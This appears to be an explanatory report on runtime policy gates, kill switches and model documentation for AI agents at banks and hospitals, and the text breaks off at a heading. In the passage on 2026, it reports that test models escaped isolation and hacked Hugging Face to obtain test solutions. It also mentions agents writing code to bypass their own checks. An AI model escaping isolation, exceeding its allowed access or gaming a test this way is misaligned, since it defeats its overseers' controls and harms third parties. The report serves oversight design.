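# Runtime policy gates and kill switches for AI systems in finance and healthcare

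## What policy gates and kill switches are

A runtime policy gate is software that checks each action of an AI system before the action takes effect. It can allow the action, block it, alter it or pass it to a person. A kill switch lets an authorised person or an automatic trigger stop the system without relying on the system to stop itself. Both operate outside the AI model, on systems already in service. The gate loosely resembles the daily limit on a bank card, and the kill switch derives from the emergency stop button on a factory machine.

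In finance and healthcare, the two controls matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that a language model picks the actions, their order and their number while the system runs, so two runs of the same task can take different routes. They have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A conventional payment program makes the same calls in an order its owner can test in advance, whereas an agent has no single order to test. This weakens documentation-based assurance, meaning confidence drawn from written descriptions and test results, such as a model card, prepared before or apart from operation.

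The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. A bank's refund agent reads customers' complaints, looks up the disputed payments and issues refunds. It normally makes 20 refunds a minute averaging $85 each, or $1,700 a minute and $102,000 an hour. A hospital's prescription agent reads the patient's record, checks that a repeat prescription is due for renewal and sends the order to the pharmacy. The bank and the hospital are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system. The company that supplies the model or system is the provider.

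### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own" is how Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it for the company's Claude models. Other software has to do the running, in a loop. For the refund agent the loop goes like this:

1. The bank's application sends the model the customer's complaint and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool takes.
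2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs: refund $85 to this account.
3. The application reads the request and runs the operation, here by calling the payment system.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model replies with another tool call or with a final answer, and the loop goes round again or ends.

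A policy gate sits between steps 2 and 3, when the refund is still only a request and no money has moved. A kill switch can cut the loop in several places. The application can stop sending the model anything, or stop running what comes back. The payment system can also reject the agent's credentials, which works even if the application has gone wrong. TechTarget lists withdrawing credentials and isolating the agent from the rest of the network among a kill switch's functions.

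Some tools are an exception to step 3 because the deployer's application does not run them. Anthropic runs web searches, web page fetches and some code on its own servers, and a single request from the deployer can set off several such operations before any reply arrives. A gate in the bank's application usually could not check them until after they had run. A bank that wants to gate every action therefore has to leave those tools disabled or rely on the provider's controls for them.

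### Inside the gate

A gate has two parts: a decision point that evaluates the request and an enforcement point that carries out the decision. According to ISACA, the professional association for IT audit and governance, many companies can already score risk, classify data and detect anomalies, but their workflows continue whatever the result because the live path has no enforcement point. For example, a company might calculate a fraud score that its payment system never reads.

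A gate on the refund agent might allow an ordinary $85 refund, reduce a refund that exceeds the purchase price to that price, block a refund to an account that never made the purchase, and escalate a very large refund to a clerk. Some recent designs can also hold an action and release it later, when more is known. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a monitor of this sort, explains that holding has limits, because an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent, and the monitor has to decide before sending if the agent needs the real result to continue.

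A decision log records each request, the rule applied to it and the outcome. The log is useful to investigators and auditors, but it is not a control by itself. In ISACA's example, an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents that the employee is not cleared to see. Even a complete record of that retrieval would only help a later investigation, because logging does not stop the assistant from showing the employee the summary.

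A gate can also consider an agent's earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Ordinary access permissions allow both steps, and neither looks wrong alone, but together they may leak data. To catch this, a gate must remember the first step when it checks the second. The simplest gates with this kind of memory count actions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that may send a report to one recipient once. A failed attempt also counts, since a failure message does not prove that nothing was sent. The same rule would keep a refund agent from paying twice after the payment system times out.

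A gate cannot apply a rule that nobody wrote. Shivakumar and colleagues kept one of their earlier policies to show this. The policy checked that the text going to the recipient was public but had no rule about where the text came from, so the agent could have sent unrelated public material in place of the report.

### Training, guardrail models, policy gates and kill switches

People use the word "guardrail" for several different controls. To see how they differ, suppose a customer's message manipulates an AI refund agent into proposing an $8,500 refund on an $85 purchase.

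The provider trains the model to resist manipulation long before the message arrives, and the deployer usually adds written instructions, such as never to refund more than the purchase price. Both make the bad tool call less likely. Kaptein and colleagues observe that instructions shift probabilities but enforce nothing, and the same is true of training, so neither can stop the $8,500 payment once the model has proposed it.

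A guardrail model is a trained classifier or a second language model that judges inputs, outputs or actions. *Tether* (2026), a paper on agents that type commands into a computer, notes that many agent products already have a second language model review each command before it runs. The reviewer may recognise a manipulative message that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also be wrong, and a message that misled the agent might well mislead the reviewer too.

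A policy gate with a written rule would compare the $8,500 with the purchase record and block the request. It would give the same answer every time for the same request and records, however persuasive the message. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that plan industrial maintenance, describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence. This judgement is about research systems and is slightly at odds with *Tether*'s remark about what companies run.

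The categories overlap when a gate uses a guardrail model as its decision point. The gate then reliably blocks whatever the model flags, but lets through anything the model misses. Many developers build their checks into the agent's own program, and Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could in principle write code to bypass them. Developers also can't audit or update such checks separately from the agent.

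A kill switch stops all refunds, sound and faulty alike. This is crude, but its designers don't have to predict what will go wrong. A circuit breaker is a related control that automatically slows or halts activity when a measured limit is crossed, for instance when the refunds in one minute exceed a set total.

TechTarget recommends placing the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop. This is sound advice because a stop that depends on the faulty component is least reliable when it is needed. TechTarget's own reason, that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it, is too broad to hold for all agents.

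A kill switch is judged by its time to stop, which runs from the first harmful action to the last one that takes effect and so begins well before anyone presses the switch. If the refund agent goes wrong while working at its usual pace and the time to stop is ten minutes, it issues 200 refunds. Those total $17,000 at $85 each, or $1.7 million at $8,500 each.

Stopping also leaves work half done. The safe state is the condition in which the stopped system and its unfinished work do the least harm. For the bank, it might mean issuing no new refunds and keeping a list of payments whose outcome is uncertain. For the hospital, it has to account for the prescription renewals that were waiting, because patients still need their medicine. The fallback is whatever takes over, whether people, simpler software or an earlier version of the system.

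### When the control itself stops working

Policy gates and kill switches are software and can fail. A broken control either blocks actions (it fails closed) or lets them through (it fails open). ISACA warns that a control layer becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined how it behaves when it breaks. TechTarget suggests that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses its network connection to the kill switch, because otherwise a network fault would leave no way to stop a malfunctioning agent.

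The choice is fairly easy for the refund agent, because failing closed and making some customers wait for $85 is better than failing open and sending $1,700 a minute out of the bank with no check. The prescription agent is harder, because a blocked renewal can leave someone without a daily medicine, while an unchecked one can send the wrong drug. Failing closed is probably still right there, but only if a pharmacist or doctor picks up the blocked renewals quickly. Otherwise, it protects some patients from the wrong drug but can leave others without their medicine.

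### Two older ideas

The policy gate comes from computer security. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force took up the problem of computers that people with different security clearances had to share, when any of those people might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

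- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The reasoning behind the requirements still holds. Anderson argued that any programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small, and that nobody has grounds for certifying a system if the mechanism is too big to test completely. The panel judged GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, by this standard and found that it suspended its memory checks while acting on a user's behalf and that, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify. The US standards agency NIST keeps the three requirements in its catalogue of security controls, in an entry reproduced by CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes that entry, not even the one for high-impact systems.

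The size requirement gives the clearest reason to distinguish policy gates from guardrail models. Present methods can completely analyze a short program that compares two amounts, but not a language model. The old idea only partly applies to AI agents, however. Anderson's monitor decided whether a user may open a file. The refund agent is already allowed to pay refunds, so its monitor must decide whether a particular refund is proper. *Kairos* concedes that the answer often depends on where information came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. Its own monitor intercepts all traffic in and out of the agent, which meets the "always invoked" requirement. The paper assumes that the monitor is tamper-proof and small.

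The kill switch comes from factory machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-replaced edition of the international emergency-stop standard, defines the emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action. The stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, and the operator should not have to weigh the consequences before using it. It holds until someone resets it by hand, which allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it. The stop can either cut power immediately or bring the machine to rest under power and then cut it. The rough equivalent in software is choosing between revoking the refund agent's credentials mid-payment and letting the current payment finish first.

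The European Union's Machinery Regulation adds two conditions that apply almost word for word to AI systems. An emergency stop must halt the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it must back up other safeguards without replacing them. The regulation also requires machines to fail closed, meaning that moving parts must stop or must not start if part of a protective device is missing or broken.

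### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Companies had begun giving agents real work. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies ranked security, compliance and auditability among the most critical requirements for deploying agents. Governments responded with guidance. In January, Singapore's digital ministry announced a framework for companies (MDDI, 2026, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), and by late May IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) had reached version 1.5. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and five partner agencies published joint advice on adopting agents, which they said were increasingly part of mission-critical environments. Yet in ISACA's assessment, most companies' AI systems could record actions but not stop them before they happened.

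On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and had not run the classifiers it uses in its public products.

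OpenAI had thus deliberately weakened both the training and the guardrail models, and the remaining isolation failed. A refund agent with a handful of tools has far less freedom to write and run code than those models had, so the incident is poor evidence of how likely such an agent is to break out. It is better evidence that a barrier outside the model can have flaws and that a capable model may find them. Two days after the disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research groups published technical reports on the incident, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

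## What model cards and other documents can and cannot show

A bank or hospital choosing an AI system has no operating records for it yet, so it starts with the provider's documents. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to describe every trained model in a standard form, so that buyers could compare models and regulators would have some idea what to ask.

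### What the documents contain

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of the original card. They hold roughly the following:

- **Model details:** the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact.
- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid.
- **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment or conditions across which performance may vary.
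- **Metrics:** the measures of performance and how the developer calculated them.
- **Evaluation data:** the data behind the test results.
- **Training data:** the data the model learned from.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the results, broken down by the factors above.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, foreseen risks and what the developer did about them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

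*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) says all this was meant to fit on a page or two. The breakdown by group is probably the most valuable part, because an average can hide worse results for a smaller group. A diagnostic model that is right for 95% of patients overall might be right for 96% of the largest group and only 86% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients.

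A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. It describes what the data contain, why they were collected, and how they were collected and processed. A hospital would read it to find out whether the patients in the training data resemble its own.

A system card covers the model and the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. This is clearly true of the refund agent. Even an excellent card for its language model could leave out the bank's instructions, the payment tool and the limits on that tool, which together determine how much money the agent can lose.

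A safety case is an argument for a claim, for example that the refund agent is safe enough to run without a clerk approving each payment. It breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. A model card can serve as evidence in a safety case, but by itself it only gives results, and the reader has to decide whether they are good enough for the job.

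### How complete they are

Many documents leave out much of this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

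The details are more worrying for a deployer than the average score. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, and companies generally said little about training data. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses did considerably better, which is somewhat reassuring for a bank.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. It also used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models for completeness. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucination and child safety.

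xAI thus did well on one measure and came joint last on the other, within the same month. The two measure different things. Stanford CRFM scored the company's openness on a wide range of subjects, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and used language models as graders. A buyer should therefore look at which items are missing and not rely on a total. Neither total says whether the results in the documents are correct.

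A bank that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, may also find little in its model card about how well the safeguards work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often warn of harmful content without giving the test method, the failures seen or the conditions under which the safeguards weaken. The number of downloads did not predict how complete a card was.

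Some products have no public model card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined 14 widely used image and video generators and found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. The paper rightly adds that missing documents do not prove missing safeguards. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that disclosure is increasingly private. That may suit a large bank, which can ask for private documents before it signs a contract, but it leaves the bank's customers and outside researchers with less to check.

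### Test results and enforced rules

Even a perfect model card for the refund agent, with all these gaps filled, would show only how the agent behaved on a sample of cases, in one configuration, at one time.

Suppose the provider ran 1,000 test complaints and the agent never refunded more than the purchase price. If the true rate of overpayment were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tests therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. The agent makes 1,200 refunds an hour, so a 0.3% rate would mean three or four overpayments an hour. To rule out more than one overpayment a day, the provider would need about 86,000 clean tests.

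Even that calculation holds only if real complaints resemble the test complaints. A fraudster who finds a wording that fools the agent will send it repeatedly, and the rate in the test is then a poor guide to how often the agent will be fooled. The configuration also changes as the bank adds its own instructions and tools and the provider releases new versions of the model.

A policy gate compares each refund with the purchase price, so its check does not depend on a sample, as long as every refund passes through the gate and the purchase records are right. But if a customer falsely reports that an $85 parcel never arrived, the gate allows an $85 refund because it complies with the rule. The provider may well have tested the agent on false complaints, and if so, the model card would be the better source on how often the agent accepts them.

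| | Model or system card | Safety case | Policy gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system achieved these results on these tests | The system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting | No action that breaks a written rule takes effect |
| Time | At release, and perhaps at later updates | Before deployment, and again after important changes | At every action while the system runs |
| Evidence | Test results and the provider's descriptions | An argument that links tests, design and operating records to the claim | The rule, tests of the gate and the decision log |
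| Who can check it | Anyone can read a public card, but few outsiders can repeat the tests | Regulators, auditors and others to whom the owner shows it | The deployer, and auditors with access to the gate and its log |
| What makes it lapse | A new model version, new instructions or tools, different users or patients | Any change that undermines an assumption in the argument | A route around the gate, wrong records, or a harm that no rule covers |

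### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already learned that a model's documented performance may not hold everywhere it is used. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized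 patients. Results from outside tests have since ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could get credit for detecting a risk that the doctor had spotted first. The developer's definition of sepsis also differed from the clinical one, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

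Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Each hospital trains the second version on its own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figures held up rather well. The old version, run silently on the same visits, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

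They still would not have told a hospital what to expect on its wards. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
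| Share of all visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its sepsis cases. The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients. Even a good model produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. A hospital can find out how many cases a model will miss and how many of its alerts will be false only by testing it on the hospital's own patients, which Wong and colleagues recommend.

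As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, seven years after its release and four years after the poor Michigan result was published.

A policy gate would not have exposed the first version's weakness either. Gates suit actions that a known limit can classify as wrong. To catch a missed diagnosis, a gate would need a rule that reliably recognises sepsis, and such a rule would make the model unnecessary.

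### What documents contribute to a gate

Documents can help buyers choose a system before they install it, which a runtime gate can't do. A hospital comparing two sepsis models, for example, needs test results, preferably from similar hospitals. Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk and the EU AI Act also call for written documentation. ISACA reasonably expects auditors to care less about written policies and more about whether a control was working at the moment of decision, but it undervalues documents when it says that the next phase of AI governance "is not more documentation".

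Documents also supply the limits that a gate enforces. Epic advises against relying on its second model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. A hospital could make this a rule by having the gate hold back the alert until the blood count arrives or the hour is over. But in the study by Wong and colleagues, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the definition within that first hour and without a blood count, so staff would need another way to find those patients. Similarly, if the provider states in the prescription agent's card that it tested the agent only on adults, the hospital can have its gate send every child's renewal to a pharmacist.

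Some harms are invisible in any single action. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, construct an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has a short credit history, so the bank's estimates for it are less certain. A cautious lending agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

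score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose a bank estimates a credit score of 700 for two applicants and approves loans at 680. With a caution setting of 1, it subtracts the full uncertainty from each estimate. If the uncertainty is 10 for the first applicant and 40 for the second, their final scores are 690 and 660, and only the first gets the loan. A gate that checks whether applicants with equal final scores are treated equally would pass every decision. The bank would still turn down the group with more uncertain estimates more often, even if both groups repay equally well.

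The breakdown by group in a model card is meant to reveal this kind of pattern. A gate could also act on it, but only after someone had chosen a statistic, such as the difference in approval rates, and set a limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander bank's AI lab propose monitors of this sort, but they have tested them only in simulations and do not claim that the monitors work in a real bank.

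### The US rule on source attributes

The United States required something close to a model card for hospital software, and has now decided to drop the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for patient records. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required any certified product that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it suits, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage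 the tool's risks.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, to remove these "model card" requirements along with 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in late October 2026 and removed only 14 criteria, but it dropped the AI requirements completely. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted requirements as displaying source attributes, keeping them up to date, and managing the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

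ONC's main reasons for proposing the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance discouraged investment. It also considers algorithm safety a matter for the federal nondiscrimination rule and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which suggests its own model card for medical devices. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

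The critics have the stronger argument. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study training data, so low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the card is useless to a buying committee. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of devices. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its contract and ask for them again at each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power.

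### Gate records as evidence in a safety case

Once a system is running, its deployer can collect evidence that the provider could not have put in a model card. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 requests it had not, raising the total to 84%. The public knows this because officials kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to obtain them.

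A safety case can use a gate's decision log in a similar way. Suppose the bank claims that its refund agent never pays a customer more than the purchase price. The claim depends on at least four others, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Every refund passes through the gate. The bank compares the refunds in the payment system with those in the decision log. In a 30-day month the agent makes about 864,000 refunds, and if the payment system shows 12 more than the gate allowed, 12 payments went around it.
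2. The gate applies the rule correctly. The bank submits refunds that are too large, including several small ones that together exceed the price, and checks that the gate blocks them.
3. The purchase records are right. Staff check a sample against receipts.
4. The gate fails closed. The bank switches it off in a drill and confirms that refunds stop.

The log can also show when the card is out of date. If the provider's tests found almost no excessive refunds and the gate now blocks 40 a day, either the agent or its customers have changed, and the bank should find out which. A log with no blocks is harder to interpret, because a well-behaved agent and a disconnected rule would both produce one.

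None of these records can show that the bank chose the right rules, so the safety case needs a separate argument that lists the ways the agent could do harm and the rule, person or other safeguard that addresses each one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set three conditions for their own design that would work well here: important actions must pass through an enforcement point, the harm must be measurable against a stated limit, and the response must arrive before serious damage. If a deployment can't meet these conditions, they advise narrowing or rejecting the design.

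## Turning laws and company rules into rules a machine can enforce

People write laws and company policies for people, who use judgement when the wording doesn't cover a case. A gate can only check a request against explicit conditions, so a bank has to turn "refund customers fairly and prevent fraud" into conditions on amounts, accounts and approvals.

### From actions to rules

A workable order is:

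1. List every action the system can take. The list should come from the agent's tools and credentials, because an agent with a general database login can change records even if its job is only to read them.
2. Rank each action by the value at risk, how hard it is to reverse and who it affects.
3. Decide whether to allow the action, limit it, require approval for it or forbid it.
4. Write the rule, including what happens when a fact it needs is missing.
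5. Name the person who owns the rule.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for controlling agents developed at Barclays and Columbia University, gives an example scale for the ranking. A possible loss is low if it is under $10,000 and high if it is over $100,000. An action is low if staff can easily reverse it and high if it is permanent. By this scale, the loss from a single $85 refund is low, but an hour of refunds comes to $102,000, which is high. The bank should therefore rank an action by the total loss it could cause before anyone stops it.

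Averaging the scores would be a mistake. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues advise that a low score on one dimension should not offset access to payments or an irreversible action. Changing the account that receives a customer's refunds costs nothing at the time, yet it could divert every later payment. The highest score is a safer guide. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Value at risk | Reversibility | Who it affects | Treatment | Owner |
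|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a complaint and its payment | Private data | A leak is permanent | Customer | Allow, for the complaint in hand | Head of data protection |
| Issue a refund | $85 each, $102,000 an hour | Bank must ask for the money back | Bank | Limit, with approval for large refunds | Head of payment operations |
| Email the outcome | Small | Permanent once sent | Customer | Limit to the address on file | Head of customer service |
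| Change the account for refunds | All later refunds | Hard | Customer and bank | Forbid | Head of fraud prevention |
| Close a complaint | Small | Staff can reopen it | Customer | Allow | Head of customer service |

The hospital can't rank actions by money alone. A repeat prescription may cost a few dollars, but the wrong one can injure someone. The hospital might therefore require a pharmacist's approval for blood thinners but let the agent renew a skin cream without one.

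A rule's owner should be able to explain it, decide on exceptions and change the limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give ownership of agents and their authority to the business side. Risk and compliance staff set policy and challenge it, and internal audit checks the result without owning any of it. Under this design, a violation can reduce an agent's authority immediately, but increasing it requires human approval and evidence.

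Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of rule templates, such as "this action needs prior approval". Compliance staff would fill in the action and the amount, so they would not have to write code for every rule.

### Errors in translation

A language model can also draft the rules from a written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that does this, and its rule format is useful even to a bank that writes its rules by hand. Each rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it covers, a condition and the exact policy sentence it is based on, so an auditor can compare the rule with its source.

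There are two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks an action while its condition is true, and a "precondition" blocks it until its condition is true. The choice matters when a fact is missing. If the bank writes "forbid refunds to a frozen account" and the account's status is unavailable, the refund goes through. If it writes "require an active account", the gate blocks the refund. Preconditions fail closed, meaning they block the action when the fact is missing, and Yu and colleagues prefer them for approvals and permissions.

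The language model made mistakes that a hurried person might make. One shop's policy was to identify each customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks found structural defects like this in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop.

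Those checks do not show whether a workable rule matches the policy's intent. A phone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in flag-only mode, where the gate logs its decisions without acting on them. Both methods are good at finding rules that block proper work but weaker at finding rules that miss harm, because the records may contain few examples of harm.

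In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then code and a mathematical proof that the code matches the specification. A person still has to check that the specification matches the policy, which is where the phone company's rule went wrong.

### What a gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate, however well they are written. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can only halt it. It proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

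Let σ be a run, meaning a sequence of actions, and let σ[..i] be its first i actions. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is some i such that every run that begins with σ[..i] also breaks it. Each violation therefore happens at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Never refund more than the purchase price" is a safety property because once the excess money leaves, the rule stays broken whatever happens next.

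A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" by halting the agent. However long the agent has been silent, it might still answer, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it. Halting the agent would also prevent it from answering.

Five years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold actions back and insert their own. Suppose every refund must have a matching entry in the bank's ledger, and the agent may make the two in either order. A refund without an entry breaks the rule only until the entry appears, so this is not a safety property. A monitor could hold the refund until the entry arrives and then release both, much as a database holds back a half-finished transaction.

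Even this monitor cannot enforce some rules. One is that an agent working on several complaints at once must eventually close every complaint it opens. The monitor releases held actions when the record so far satisfies the rule. If the agent always opens a new complaint before closing the last one still open, the record never satisfies the rule, and the monitor would hold everything forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove this limit for programs that open and close files or other resources. Their proof assumes that the monitor must leave a compliant run unchanged, including the order of its actions.

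As *Kairos* points out, holding back actions also fails when the agent needs a real response from outside. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents whose actions are irreversible. A gate that must allow or block each action immediately can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't retract a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. Ray shows that such gates are again limited to safety properties they can check from the facts and history available to them.

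Adding a deadline only partly solves the problem. "Confirm every refund within 24 hours" is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the gate halts the agent. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to distinguish events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The bank can still enforce a related rule that blocks new refunds while any confirmation is more than 24 hours late.

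Secrecy rules are hard to enforce for a different reason. Whether an email reveals something about another customer's account depends on what the agent would have written if that account had been different, which a monitor cannot determine from a single run. Schneider therefore concludes that monitors cannot enforce information-flow rules exactly. The usual solution is a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as blocking all emails after the agent reads another customer's account, although this also blocks some harmless emails.

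### One action or a sequence

A policy gate can enforce a limit of $2,000 per refund by checking only the current request. To enforce a ban on emailing after reading certain records, which would stop the leak that Kaptein and colleagues describe, it must also check what the agent did earlier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most current defences check calls one at a time.

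Schneider's example of a sequence rule forbids sending after reading a file. A machine that enforces it needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the agent first reads a file, and then rejects any attempt to send. The hard part is listing all the ways to send. If the list omits posting to a web form, an agent that can do so could still send data after reading a file.

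Sometimes the bank can achieve the same aim with either a rule about a single action or a rule about the agent's history. *Tether* gives an example of both. The single-action version names the one report file that an agent may upload. The history version forbids uploading any file that was copied from a confidential server list and has not been rewritten since. Naming the permitted files is simpler and probably safer when there are few of them, but the gate would block every new report until someone added it to the list. The history version works best when copying and writing are separate tools. If the agent types free-form commands instead, the gate has to infer from the text what each command does.

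Rules can require actions to happen in a particular order, as well as forbid dangerous sequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a rule language with terms such as "before" and "after". A bank could use it to require the agent to identify a customer before opening an account record.

### A model of rules about paths

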